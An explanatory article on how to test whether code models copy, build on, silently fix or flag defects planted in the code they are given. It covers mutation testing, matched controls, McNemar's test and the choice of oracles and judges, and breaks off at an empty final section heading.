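# Measuring whether code models notice or silently reproduce defects planted in their context

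## What can a code model do when the code it is given contains a defect?

A code model is a large language model that writes computer programs. It learns by predicting text, including a great deal of source code. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) described one of the first, OpenAI's Codex, a model of the GPT family trained further on 159 gigabytes of Python from public projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. Descendants of Codex later powered GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code while a programmer types.

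Programmers seldom ask such a model for a program out of nothing. They ask for the next piece of a program that exists already, and programs that exist already contain mistakes. The model reads the mistake before it writes. It may then repeat the mistake, rely on it, repair it or mention it, and an experimenter can find out which by leaving a known error in the code on purpose: a planted defect. Here is a small one, in Python:

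```python
def sum_first(values, n):
    """Return the sum of the first n values."""
    total = 0
    for i in range(n - 1):
        total += values[i]
    return total
```

According to the docstring (the line in triple quotation marks), the function should return the sum of the first n values. But `range(n - 1)` makes the loop run only n − 1 times, so the function leaves out the nth value. This is called an off-by-one error. For the values 5, 8, 2 and n = 2, the function returns 5 instead of 13. Suppose the user then asks for a sibling function, `mean_first(values, n)`, that returns the mean of the first n values. For the same input, `mean_first` should return 6.5.

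Models now write much of the code that later models read. Google (2026) put the AI-generated share of its new code at 75%. *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the share of GitHub pull requests (proposed changes to a project) that began as an AI agent's draft rose from 17% in March to over 40% in September. If one model repeats a defect, the next model can therefore encounter it in two places instead of one.

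### What the model reads

The context is everything that the model reads before it writes, and the tool around the model decides what goes into it.

In autocompletion, the model fills in code at the cursor. GitHub (2023) explained how Copilot put together its prompt at that time. The first version used only the code before the cursor in the file being edited. Later versions added the code after the cursor and passages from other open files. Models fast enough for autocompletion could take in only about 6,000 characters, so the software searched the open files for passages that resembled the code around the cursor. GitHub's engineers found that a very low threshold for a match gave the best suggestions. That size limit is out of date, but selection by resemblance matters here because it can bring a defect into the prompt. A programmer who starts typing `mean_first` is writing code that looks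 a lot like `sum_first`, so the search is likely to fetch `sum_first` along with its defect. Other assistants can fetch the same code by other methods. For example, Continue's *Context selection* documentation lists the definitions of functions that the programmer is calling, along with imported and recently edited files.

In chat, the model receives the user's question and the earlier turns of the conversation along with the code. GitHub's *Understanding Copilot Context* lists open files and the cursor position as sources for both chat answers and suggestions.

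An agent collects most of its context itself. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes a loop in which the model gathers context, takes action and verifies the result, over dozens of steps if needed. The context fills up with the conversation, file contents, command output and a file of standing project instructions. When it is nearly full, the tool condenses the conversation into a summary that keeps the user's requests and key pieces of code but may lose detailed instructions from early on. So a defective function could in principle remain in the context after an instruction to watch for defects has been lost.

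### Why pretraining predicts more bugs after a bug

Developers train a code model in stages. In the first and largest, pretraining, the model goes through real files and predicts each token (a word or fragment of code) from the tokens before it. Training lowers the average of

$$-\log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $x_t$ is the token that really came next and $p$ is the probability that the model gave it. Whether the program works appears nowhere in this quantity. The best score goes to the model whose probabilities match what programmers actually wrote.

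Mistakes in real files come in clusters. A programmer who misunderstood `range` in one function probably misunderstood it in the next, or copied the first function to make the second, and in a project with no tests, both mistakes can survive. Suppose that 2% of sibling loops stop one value short after a correct loop, and 20% do after a loop with the off-by-one error. A model that gives the short loop a 20% chance after `sum_first` will then score better in pretraining than a model that sticks to 2%. Pretraining should therefore make a model more likely to write a bug after a bug, though most of its continuations would still be correct.

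Chen and colleagues predicted this for Codex, expecting it to "complete confused code with confused code, insecure code with insecure code", however well it could write otherwise. They also expected off-by-one errors to be common on GitHub. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, gave the same explanation in the *Alignment Newsletter*, writing that a model that has learned mainly to predict the next token has likely learned that more buggy code should follow buggy code. Codex did write worse code after buggy examples, though commenters under the summary disputed whether matching the context in this way counts as misalignment.

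Later training partly counteracts this. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on examples of the behaviour they want. In an early example, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Codex on correctly implemented functions. The resulting model, Codex-S, solved 37.7% of 164 hand-written problems at the first attempt, compared with 28.8% for Codex. For agents, *CodeScout* (2026) describes a common method called rejection sampling, in which a stronger model attempts many tasks and developers train a smaller model on the successful attempts. Other groups use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts and a reward, often for passing tests, strengthens whatever led to success.

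Some of this material reverses the pattern of the pretraining files. *SWE-Next* (2026) ran 102,582 candidate tasks from Python projects and kept 2,308. The agent runs it selected for training included "recovery successes", in which a test fails and the agent then repairs the code until the tests pass. In those runs, working code follows broken code, but the agent has a failing test to alert it to the problem, which a model given `sum_first` lacks. Tests also assess only the code they run. A test of `mean_first` penalises a wrong mean, but it gives the same mark to a model that corrects `sum_first` and explains the change as to one that works around `sum_first` without mentioning the error. Training on instructions and on human judgements of the answers can reward the explanation, if the judges value it.

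### The possible responses

The table shows what a model can do with the request for `mean_first`. The third column gives the result for the values 5, 8, 2 and n = 2, where 6.5 is correct.

| Response | What the model does | Result | `sum_first` afterwards | Does the user hear of the defect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce | Writes a new loop over `range(n - 1)` and divides by `n` | 2.5 | Wrong | No |
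| Build on | Writes `return sum_first(values, n) / n` | 2.5 | Wrong | No |
| Silent fix, by avoiding the defect | Writes `return sum(values[:n]) / n` | 6.5 | Wrong | No |
| Silent fix, by correcting it | Changes `range(n - 1)` to `range(n)`, then calls `sum_first` | 6.5 | Right | No |
| Flag without fixing | Writes `mean_first` and remarks that `sum_first` stops one value early | 6.5 or 2.5 | Wrong | Yes |
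| Flag and fix | Corrects `sum_first`, writes `mean_first` and reports the change | 6.5 | Right | Yes |
| Unrelated error | Writes `return sum(values[:n]) / len(values)` | 4.33 | Wrong | No |

A silent fix can leave the user worse off even if `mean_first` now works correctly. If the model avoids `sum_first`, the project has two functions that handle "the first n values" differently. If the model corrects `sum_first`, it may break code elsewhere that passes n + 1 to make up for the missing value. The user can weigh these problems only if the model flags the defect.

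How a model can respond to a defect depends on the tool. In autocompletion, it can only insert text at the cursor, so it can't correct `sum_first` further up and can flag the defect only in a code comment. In chat, it can mention the defect in its answer. An agent can edit both functions, run them and report what it found. A lack of flags in autocompletion is therefore little evidence of whether the same model would flag the defect in chat or as an agent.

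The table includes the unrelated error because models make mistakes whatever code they are given. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) concludes that all models tend to produce buggy code to some extent. Even with a correct `sum_first` in the prompt, some would divide by `len(values)`, and some would write `range(n - 1)` because that mistake is so common in their training data. To measure the planted defect's effect, an experimenter needs a matched control, which is the same prompt with `range(n)` in place of `range(n - 1)`. The difference in any outcome between the two prompts is the context effect.

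### Reproducing, building on and general decline

The usual score for a code model is pass@1, the probability that a single sampled output passes all the tests. Chen and colleagues defined it as a case of pass@k, the probability that at least one of k samples passes. They drew n samples for each problem, counted the c samples that passed, and averaged

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

over the problems. For k = 1 this comes to c/n: if 120 of 200 versions of `mean_first` pass, pass@1 is 0.6. With agents, the researchers of *SWE-Next* use the same name for the percentage of tasks on which the agent's final change passes the benchmark's evaluation.

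The tests in this calculation are the oracle, the general word for whatever decides whether an output is right. A poor oracle can accept defective code. If the only test uses the values 6 and 0 with n = 2, a version of `mean_first` that skips the last value will pass, because the skipped value is zero and the function still returns the correct mean of 3.

Even a good test suite doesn't distinguish reproducing a defect from building on it. Both give 2.5 and fail for the same input, so pass@1 counts them as the same. The difference matters if somebody later repairs `sum_first`. A `mean_first` that calls `sum_first` will then return the right answer, but one with its own copy of the loop will stay wrong, and whoever made the repair has no reason to look there.

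Reproducing a defect and building on it are also evidence of different things about the model. To reproduce the defect, the model has to write the faulty expression again when it could have written the correct one. To build on it, the model only has to assume that a function matches its docstring, as careful programmers routinely do when they reuse code. Building on a defect therefore shows that the model did not act on the defect, but not that it tends to write bugs.

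In general decline, the output after a defective context contains more defects of any kind, such as the wrong divisor `len(values)`, a misspelt variable or a forgotten empty list. One wrong divisor in a single output is just an unrelated error, so general decline can be detected only as a gap in error rates between the defective context and the matched control. Pretraining gives reason to expect it alongside reproduction, because a sloppy function is evidence of a sloppy file, and sloppy files contain all sorts of errors. But a model might also do worse because the input is unusual, and then the gap would not come from matching the quality of the file.

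Studies often merge the three because they report only a pass rate. *Coding in a Bubble?* (2026) measured how well models adapt existing code to a new setting when the code contains "context adaptation bugs", places where it does not fit its new surroundings. GPT-4o reached a pass@1 of 53.20%, against 68.67% when it completed the code from scratch. Across the models studied, pass@1 fell by an average of 23.16% in relative terms. This large drop is hard to interpret because some of the failures may be bugs that the model left in place, some may be new code that failed because of those bugs, and some may be new mistakes. The baseline also gave the models no code to adapt, whereas a matched control would have given them a correct version, so part of the drop could come from the work of adapting code rather than from the bugs.

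The remedy depends on the kind of failure. If the model builds on a defective function, repairing that function is enough. If it reproduces the defect, someone also has to find and repair the copies. If its code gets worse in general, there is no pattern to search for, so all of the output needs closer review.

### Functional bugs and security weaknesses

The error in `sum_first` is a functional bug: the program gives a wrong answer to ordinary input, and an ordinary test can catch it. A security weakness may produce no wrong answers. Files encrypted with an outdated cipher still decrypt correctly, so every test of that behaviour passes, but an attacker with modern hardware can read them. Researchers label such weaknesses using the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the standard catalogue of software weakness types. The outdated cipher falls under CWE-327, "Use of a broken or risky cryptographic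 algorithm". The two classes overlap. Off-by-one errors, for example, are listed as CWE-193 because in a language like C, a loop that runs one step too far can write past the end of its memory and let an attacker exploit the program.

Models write a lot of code that is correct but exploitable, meaning that it passes its functional tests but is still open to attack. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI-generated code security has stalled at 56%* that the security firm Veracode followed more than 100 models for a year, and that the share of AI-generated code passing its security checks stayed at 56%. Veracode sells security testing, so it has an interest in the problem, but the figure suggests that a functional score can miss many security flaws.

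If the context contains the outdated cipher and the prompt asks for a sibling function that encrypts messages, a model that reproduces the weakness can score a perfect pass@1 in both the defective context and the matched control. The context effect on that score is then zero. To detect the weakness, the experimenter needs another oracle, which can be a working exploit, a static analyser (a program that searches code for known bad patterns without running it), or a human or model judge that reads the code.

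## How can mutation testing supply the defects to plant?

Mutation testing began as a way to check whether a programmer's tests would catch mistakes. A tool deliberately puts mistakes into a function such as `sum_first`, then runs the tests on the altered code. Richard Lipton proposed the idea in a student paper in 1971 and developed it with two colleagues in *Hints on Test Data Selection* (DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, 1978).

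Mutation testing starts from a program that passes its tests, here a correct `sum_first` that loops over `range(n)`. The tool applies mutation operators, which are fixed rules for small edits, such as swapping + for − or shifting a loop bound by one. Each edit produces one mutant. The tool then runs all the tests on each mutant. If any test fails, the tests have killed the mutant. If they all pass, the mutant survives, and the programmer has found a mistake that the tests would miss.

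| Mutation operator | Edit to the correct `sum_first` | Result for 6, 0 and n = 2 (correct: 6) | Result for 5, 8, 2 and n = 2 (correct: 13) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-by-one | `range(n)` becomes `range(n - 1)` | 6 | 5 |
| Misplaced return | `return total` moves inside the loop | 6 | 5 |
| Operator swap | `+=` becomes `-=` | −6 | −13 |
| Changed constant | `total = 0` becomes `total = 1` | 7 | 14 |

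The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests kill, leaving out equivalent mutants:

$$\text{mutation score} = \frac{\text{mutants killed}}{\text{mutants that are not equivalent}}$$

A test with the values 6 and 0 kills two of the four mutants in the table, for a score of 50%. Adding the test with 5, 8 and 2 raises the score to 100%.

An equivalent mutant behaves like the original for every input, so no test can kill it. Suppose a function finds the largest integer in a list with the line `if v > best: best = v`. Changing `>` to `>=` makes the function also update `best` when `v` equals `best`, which replaces a number with the same number.

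Mutation testing depends on two assumptions about real bugs. One is the competent programmer hypothesis, which says that real bugs are small deviations from correct programs. Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980) stated it formally in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*. Let f be the function a program P ought to compute, and P\* the function it does compute. If a competent programmer wrote P, then either P\* = f, or some program Q "close" to P has Q\* = f.

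The other assumption, the coupling effect, is that tests that catch simple errors also tend to catch much more complex ones. *Hints on Test Data Selection* supports this with tests that killed all of more than 22,000 selected mutants with several changes each. In *The Theory of Composite Faults*, Gopinath, Jensen and Groce call the theory behind the effect incomplete and discuss fault masking, in which one fault hides the effect of another for some inputs.

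### Testing the model instead of the tests

To test a code model, an experimenter can put the mutant in the model's context. The model then takes the place of the tests, and the original program is a ready-made matched control.

Li and Shin (2024), in *Mutation-based Consistency Testing for Evaluating the Code Understanding Capability of LLMs*, mutated solutions from HumanEval-X. This dataset extends HumanEval, the problem set that Chen and colleagues wrote for Codex, to more programming languages. Li and Shin showed GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a description and a solution, and asked for a 1 if the two matched completely and a 2 otherwise. A model received the mutants of a solution only if it had accepted the correct version, and its score was the percentage of mutants it rejected. GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5, although adding one worked example to the prompt greatly improved GPT-3.5's performance.

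Li and Shin asked the models to look for a mismatch, whereas a user who asks for `mean_first` gives no such hint. Both experiments can use the same mutant, but only the request for new code can show whether the model reproduces the defect or builds on it.

An experimenter who is planting defects wants mutants that at least one test kills, because the failing test proves that the defect is real. This differs from improving tests, where programmers learn most from the mutants that survive.

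The coupling effect is a claim about tests, so it doesn't apply to models. A model that notices an off-by-one error like `range(n - 1)` could still miss a misunderstanding that runs through three functions. The competent programmer hypothesis still matters because it is the main reason to think small edits resemble the bugs a model encounters in real files.

### Where the defects can come from

Rule-based operators give the experimenter the most control. The experimenter picks the operator and the line, knows the correct expression, and can make thousands of mutants with little effort. Another reason to use them, given by Otterson (2026) in *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code*, is that the defect is independent of any model under test.

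Rule-based tools are weak on realism. *A Comprehensive Study on Large Language Models for Mutation Testing* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared several ways of making mutants on 851 real Java bugs. Of the mutants from Major, a rule-based tool, 97.6% compiled, none were duplicates and 2.0% were equivalent, but almost 70% differed from the original by a single edit to the syntax tree. Real bugs can involve choices for which these tools have no rule. *LLMorpheus* (Tip, Bell and Schäfer, 2024) describes a JavaScript library that formatted negative time-zone offsets wrongly because it lacked a call to `Math.abs`. The rule-based tool StrykerJS has no operator that removes that call, and adding one for every such function would produce an overwhelming number of mutants.

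LLMorpheus uses a language model to write the mutants. It replaces a condition, a part of a loop header or a part of a function call with the word PLACEHOLDER, shows the model the original fragment, and asks for three buggy replacements. For the time-zone library, one mutant replaced `Math.abs` with `Math.round` elsewhere in the same file. When Tip and colleagues tried LLMorpheus on four real bugs, it produced either the original bug or a mutant that failed the same tests in each case.

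Wang and colleagues measured the gain in realism by checking whether the tests that expose a real bug also detect the mutants. The detection rate was 76.47% for approaches using large language models and 44.15% for rule-based ones. However, a larger share of the language-model mutants were unusable. Of those that GPT-4o wrote, 76.4% compiled, 7.8% were duplicates and 3.1% were equivalent. For planting defects, this mostly means extra work, because the experimenter can discard the unusable mutants.

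SMART, the system in *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026), brings real bugs into the process. For each piece of code, it searches 130,000 real bugs and their fixes for similar cases and gives them to the model as examples. Its developers also fine-tuned models on 13,760 mutants that had behaved like real bugs. In one case, the search returned a bug in which a programmer had confused rows with columns, and the model then changed `getRowCount()` to `getColumnCount()` in the target code. To compare a mutant m with a real bug b, the researchers used the Ochiai coefficient,

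$$\text{Ochiai}(m, b) = \frac{|F_m \cap F_b|}{\sqrt{|F_m| \times |F_b|}},$$

where $F_m$ and $F_b$ are the sets of tests that fail on each. If the mutant fails four tests and the real bug fails just one of those four, the coefficient is 1/√4 = 0.5. SMART averaged 0.38, compared with 0.26 for an earlier prompt without the search or the fine-tuning. So even its mutants often fail different tests from the bugs they are meant to resemble.

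Mutants like these give the experimenter less control over which defects appear. A language model writes code to which it assigns high probability, and a similar model under test may assign that code high probability too, which could make the defect easier to reproduce and harder to notice. Taking the mutants from a different model family reduces this risk but may not remove it, since models learn from much the same code.

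A more radical method changes the task description instead of the code. In *Intent-Based Mutation Testing*, Hamidi, Khanfir and Papadakis (2026) masked one word of a description at a time, had a small language model fill the gap, and had GPT-3.5 write a program for the altered description. The resulting programs resemble what a programmer who misunderstood the task might write. After the researchers removed redundant mutants, more than 23% of the rest survived tests that killed all the conventional mutants. But the new program may differ from the original in every line, so a matched control would differ from it in style and structure as well as correctness. Any of these differences could affect what the model being tested writes.

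If the experimenter uses real bugs with their fixes, there is no need to show that the bugs are realistic, and the fixed version can serve as the control. But the experimenter can't choose the type of bug or its position, and a fix may be mixed with unrelated changes. The model may also have seen the bug before. Haroon, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Impact of Code Changes on the Fault Localizability*, rejected the public collections Defects4J and BugsInPy because language models have already seen them in training.

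Code with unfixed bugs, such as the insecure code in public repositories, is the most realistic source of defects but gives the experimenter the least control. Someone has to establish that the code is defective and then write a correct version for comparison, and may change other things while writing it.

### Checking that a mutant is a fair test

The mutant must compile, or in Python at least run. A model that objects to a missing bracket has only noticed broken syntax.

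A planted mutant must also fail a test that the original passes, which proves that the two are not equivalent. A mutant that passes every test may be equivalent to the original, or the tests may be weak, and no program can tell which in every case. Budd and colleagues showed that an automatic method for generating fully adequate test data would also decide whether two programs are equivalent, which no method can do for most programming languages of interest.

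*Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (Shu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that 4% to 39% of mutants are equivalent. Tip and colleagues found 20%, but only among surviving mutants, where the share is higher because tests have already removed many of the non-equivalent ones. Shu and colleagues found that fine-tuned language models detect equivalent mutants better than older methods do, while models that only receive a prompt do worse. An experimenter who plants only mutants that make a test fail doesn't need such a detector, because the failure shows that the mutant isn't equivalent.

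Leaving equivalent mutants in would distort the results. If 10 of 100 planted mutants are equivalent, a model that flags every real defect and nothing else scores only 90%. A model that also flags the harmless `>=` scores higher because its false alarm is counted as a detection, and one that copies `>=` into new code is counted as reproducing a defect that doesn't exist.

Agents can run the project's tests, and a failing test would lead them straight to the defect. In *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, Kiele, Saad and colleagues (2026) gave a language model a problem, its correct solution and a few basic tests, and asked for a subtle bug that would pass those tests. They then used a much larger hidden test suite to check that the bug was real. On HumanEval, 87.7% of the mutants passed the basic tests and failed a hidden one. The rate fell to 12.2% when the model did not see the basic tests,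 and was 4.4% for the rule-based tool mutmut. An experimenter could leave the basic tests in the project for the agent to run and keep the larger suite as the oracle.

Finally, the model must be able to recognise the defect from what it sees. Consider this function:

```python
def shipping_cost(weight_kg):
    return 5.50 + 1.20 * weight_kg
```

Suppose a mutation operator changed the fee from 4.50 to 5.50. The mutant runs and fails the shop's hidden test, so it isn't equivalent to the original. But nothing in the context shows that the fee should be 4.50. If the user asks for `express_cost` and the model reuses 5.50, it has done what a careful programmer would do with the same information, so this shouldn't count as a reproduced defect.

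The test becomes fair if the docstring or a price list in the context gives a base fee of 4.50. A model should be able to detect some wrong constants, such as `SECONDS_PER_HOUR = 3601`, without such support. The off-by-one error in `sum_first` is also fair, because the docstring specifies the first n values.

Haroon and colleagues automated this check. They kept a mutant only if at least one of their ten language models could find the faulty line from the program and its description. This removes many impossible cases, but it makes the filter depend on the models being tested. A defect that a human reader could recognise is dropped if all ten models miss it, so the remaining set may be too easy. A lucky guess can also keep an unfair mutant in the set. Having people read exactly what the model will see avoids both problems but takes more work.

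Even a recognisable change may not matter to developers. *Practical Mutation Testing at Scale* (2021) reports that Google never generates mutants in "arid" lines, such as debug logging, because developers see little value in testing them. A model that doesn't mention a changed log message may therefore have detected the change but treated it as too minor to report.

A sound set of mutants can still give a false result if the software around the experiment is faulty. Otterson compared how well models from two companies write tests that kill mutants. An early analysis found a very large difference between them (p = 9.5 × 10⁻⁶⁶), but almost all of it came from an output limit that had cut off the more verbose model's replies.

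### Placement, number, subtlety and distance

The experimenter must then decide where the model will meet the defect. Each placement in the table sets a different problem.

| Placement | Example | What the model faces |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix: the unfinished function itself | `mean_first` already begins with `for i in range(n - 1):` | It must continue from the defect, as in the benchmark buggy-HumanEval, and may be able only to compensate for it |
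| Sibling function in the same file | `sum_first` stands above the cursor | It can copy the loop, call the function or avoid it |
| Another file | `sum_first` is in `stats.py`, and the user is editing `report.py` | It meets the defect only if the tool fetches that file |
| Test | `assert sum_first([5, 8, 2], 2) == 5` | The test contradicts the docstring |
| Documentation | The project guide gives 5 as the result of `sum_first([5, 8, 2], 2)` | The guide contradicts correct code |

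When the defect is in another file, the experimenter has to check that the file reached the model. Otherwise a correct `mean_first` may only mean that the search missed `stats.py`. A model would normally learn what the code should do from its tests and documentation, so if the defect is planted there, something else in the context must show that the test or documentation is wrong, or the defect is just a different specification.

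The number of defects creates a similar problem. A loop over `range(n - 1)` looks like a slip if it appears in one of four sibling functions, but if it appears in all four, it looks like a convention that a new programmer on the project might reasonably follow. Adding copies may make a model more likely to reproduce the pattern, but it also weakens the case that reproducing it is an error. A clear docstring on each function keeps the test fair.

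A defect can be subtle because it fails few tests or because it is hard to see in the code. Kiele and colleagues measured subtlety by the share of the hidden tests that a mutant fails, with a lower share meaning a subtler mutant. They also told the model not to use arbitrary "magic numbers", which rules out artificial bugs such as a special case for n = 37. But a defect can be easy to see and still fail few tests, or the reverse. In `sum_first`, both `total -= values[i]` and `range(n - 1)` give wrong answers for most inputs, yet the minus sign looks much odder in a function that is supposed to add. The type of fault can also affect how often a model finds it. In the Python programs of Haroon and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 located 58.75% of misplaced returns but only 31.86% of wrong Boolean operators. A comparison between two placements should therefore use the same mix of mutation operators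 in both.

Distance is the amount of text between the defect and the place where the model writes. Haroon and colleagues planted faults in every quarter of their programs and asked models for the faulty line. Of the faults the models located, 56% were in the first quarter of the program and 6% in the last. The models had no new code to write, so this result shows an effect of position in the file. When a model adds a function at the end, the first quarter is also the farthest away, so the effects of position and distance could work against each other. To separate them, an experimenter must vary the positions of the defect and the new function independently.

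The surrounding code also affects whether a model finds a fault. Haroon and colleagues took programs in which a model had located a fault and made changes that don't affect the program's behaviour, such as adding misleading comments and names or code that never runs. The models then missed the same fault in 78% of cases. Some of that drop may be chance, since a model that found a fault by luck could miss it on an identical second attempt. Still, the result suggests that the control should be as cluttered as the defective file, and that results from a tidy ten-line example may not hold in a real project.

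### Limiting recall of memorised solutions

A model may have seen a public benchmark's correct solutions during training. It could then write a correct function from memory even though the context contains a defect, which would look like a silent fix even if the model hadn't noticed the defect. The matched control doesn't remove this problem, because the memorised solution passes in both prompts. The context effect therefore shrinks towards zero, and the model seems less sensitive to defects than it is.

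Fresh mutants partly solve the problem of memorization. If a tool picks the mutation operator and the line at random just before the experiment, the resulting program has probably never appeared in any training data, so the model can't recall where the bug is. The experimenter can also make new mutants for each new model, whereas a fixed benchmark loses its value once it enters the training data.

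However, the model may still be familiar with the original program. Li and Shin, Kiele and colleagues, and Hamidi and colleagues all started from HumanEval problems, which have been public since 2021. A model that remembers the solution can spot a new mutant by comparing the two, without working out what the code does. Haroon and colleagues renamed variables and added comments partly to expose this kind of matching. A stronger safeguard is to mutate programs the model can't have seen, such as private code or code written after its training data ends.

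## How can noticing and reproducing a planted defect be scored?

The matched control shows whether a planted defect changes what a model writes, but not how well the model would do with unrelated code or no code. A full experiment therefore gives the model each task with the defective code, with the matched control, with unrelated code, and with no code.

### Four versions of each task

| Condition | Code in the prompt | What the error rate shows |
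|---|---|---|
| Defective context | `sum_first` with `range(n - 1)` | Errors after reading the planted defect |
| Matched control | `sum_first` with `range(n)` | Errors after reading the same code without the defect |
| Irrelevant code | A correct function of equal length on another subject, such as formatting dates | Errors after an equally long prompt with nothing useful to copy |
| No extra code | None | The model's usual errors on this task |

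All four conditions use the same request, instructions, tools and sampling settings. The request must also make sense without `sum_first`, or the last two conditions would be unfair.

The comparison between the first two conditions matters most. Their prompts differ by only a few characters, so length, subject, style and task difficulty can't explain a difference in results.

The other two conditions help to interpret that difference. If the model makes fewer errors with the matched control than with irrelevant code, the correct `sum_first` is helping, perhaps because the model copies its loop. Comparing the defective context only with an empty prompt would mix the loss of this help with the harm from the defect, but it would still help a team decide whether to leave a defective file out of the prompt. Comparing the defective context with the matched control shows what the team would gain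 by repairing the file.

Adding irrelevant code as a control rules out length as an explanation. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that models did worse on longer inputs even when the added material was only whitespace. The effect on coding can be small. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), irrelevant material cut Qwen3.5-27B's average reasoning on a set of programming problems from 22,837 to 17,429 tokens, but its accuracy fell only from 87% to 85%. The added code should be unrelated to the task. For this reason, *Sense and Sensitivity* (2025) placed the target code at 11 positions among 20 to 80 unrelated pieces of code.

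Experimenters can add further controls to answer narrower questions. *Coding in a Bubble?* studied code that doesn't fit its new surroundings. In one control, it replaced this code with placeholders, but the model could use them to find where to work. It therefore added another control with ordinary bugs in the same places, to test whether code that doesn't fit its surroundings does more harm than code that would be wrong anywhere.

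### The context effect and a paired test

For task $i$, let $Y_i^D$ be 1 if the outcome occurs with the defective context and 0 if it doesn't, and let $Y_i^C$ be the same for the matched control. Over $N$ tasks, the context effect is

$$\text{context effect} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(Y_i^D - Y_i^C\right).$$

A study can score whether the model copies the planted defect, writes code that fails a test, flags the defect, or introduces defects of another kind, which measures a general decline in code quality. Each outcome needs its own calculation.

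Here is an invented example with 200 tasks, where the outcome is that the planted kind of defect appears in the model's output.

| | Appears with the control | Does not appear with the control | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Appears with the planted defect** | 20 | 50 | 70 |
| **Does not appear with the planted defect** | 10 | 120 | 130 |
| **Total** | 30 | 170 | 200 |

The defect appears in 35% of outputs with the defective context and 15% with the control, so the context effect is 20 percentage points. Of the 200 tasks, 50 show the defect only with the defective context and 10 only with the control. The other 140 have the same result in both conditions and don't affect the difference, so the effect can also be calculated as (50 − 10)/200.

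McNemar's test asks whether chance could explain the imbalance between 50 and 10. If the planted defect made no difference, each of the 60 tasks whose result changed would be equally likely to change in either direction, like a coin toss. On average, 30 would show the defect only with the defective context, with a standard deviation of √60/2, or about 3.9. The observed 50 is more than five standard deviations above 30. In general, if $b$ tasks change in one direction and $c$ in the other,

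$$z = \frac{b - (b+c)/2}{\sqrt{b+c}/2} = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}, \qquad \chi^2 = z^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{40^2}{60} \approx 26.7.$$

A value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level, and a value of 26.7 or more would occur by chance less than once in a million experiments. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) used this formula to compare a model's answers to the same prompts in Chinese and English. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) used a more conservative version, which subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it and would give 25.4 here.

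An ordinary test for two independent groups would use only the totals, 70 and 30, as if they came from 400 unrelated tasks. It would give a statistic of 21.3 regardless of which results belong to the same task. McNemar's test takes this pairing into account. It would give 40 if 40 tasks showed the defect only with the defective context and none only with the control, but 16 if those counts were 70 and 30.

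Pairing can also reduce the number of test items needed. Across 40 comparisons between models on a public leaderboard, the usual unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times as many items as the paired one (Kotawala, 2026, *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*).

McNemar's test assumes that the tasks are independent. If an experimenter makes ten mutants from each of 20 programs, the 200 tasks contain less information than tasks from 200 separate programs would. Kotawala found a similar problem in a benchmark of exam questions. The benchmark could not reliably resolve four of the nine gaps between neighbouring models, and this rose to six after allowing for similarity among questions on the same subject.

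Because outputs are sampled randomly, a model can answer the same prompt differently on two runs. The experimenter can estimate how many of the 60 changes come from sampling alone by running the matched control twice and counting how many results change. The experimenter can also draw several outputs per prompt and compare the share that contain the defect, using a paired test for proportions instead of McNemar's test.

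### Deciding whether the output contains the defect

These numbers all depend on the oracle that decides whether an output contains the defect. For `mean_first`, the wrong value returned in a test can help identify the bug. In the earlier example, 2.5 points to the planted defect and 4.33 to the wrong divisor. To check whether the model's code builds on the defect or reproduces it, the experimenter can repair `sum_first` and run the code again, since only a copied loop will still give 2.5. Several inputs are better than one because two different bugs can give the same wrong answer by coincidence.

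Functional tests are much less useful for detecting security weaknesses. *SecReason* (2026) tested six models on two benchmarks and counted the programs that passed the functional tests but failed a security test. Their share ranged across models from 13.2% to 35.6% on one benchmark and from 42.6% to 61.3% on the other.

A working exploit is the strongest evidence of a weakness, but a failed one doesn't prove that the code is safe. In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) wrote attacks on seven weaknesses in model-written code, and six succeeded. The seventh, a malicious archive meant to write files outside the intended folder, failed because Python 3.12 blocked it, but the weak pattern was still in the code. An experimenter measuring whether models copy weak patterns should count this case as a reproduction, while one measuring the resulting harm might not.

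Static analysers are quick and consistent, but the standard ones can be very poor at separating safe code from unsafe code. *SPLASH* (Rahman, Akil and colleagues, 2026) found that analysers reported the right weakness in only 15% of insecure programs and gave false alarms on 12% of secure ones. Many weaknesses are missing checks, which leave no pattern for a rule to match. But an experimenter knows the planted pattern in advance and can write a rule that searches new code for the outdated cipher, provided that the model calls the cipher in a recognisable way.

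A model judge can recognise a missing check or an unfamiliar version of the same weakness, but irrelevant details can sway it. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) added comments to programs without changing what they did. When the comments misdescribed the task, the share of correct Java programs that GPT-4o accepted fell from 86.5% to 59.8%. When a comment called the code correct, the share of wrong Java programs that Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught fell from 84.8% to 65.5%. *Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) changed the judge's prompt but not the code. Distracting material reduced one GPT-based judge's accuracy on generated tests from 77.46% to 62.51%.

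These biases could create a false context effect if models write different comments after reading defective code. The experimenter can strip the comments before judging the code, as Rahman and colleagues did, and hide which condition each output came from. If the judge compares two programs, the experimenter can run the comparison in both orders, as Zhao and colleagues recommend, to guard against a preference for the first. Newer judges may be less prone to these biases than the ones in these studies, but the precautions take little effort.

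### Recognising a flag in free text

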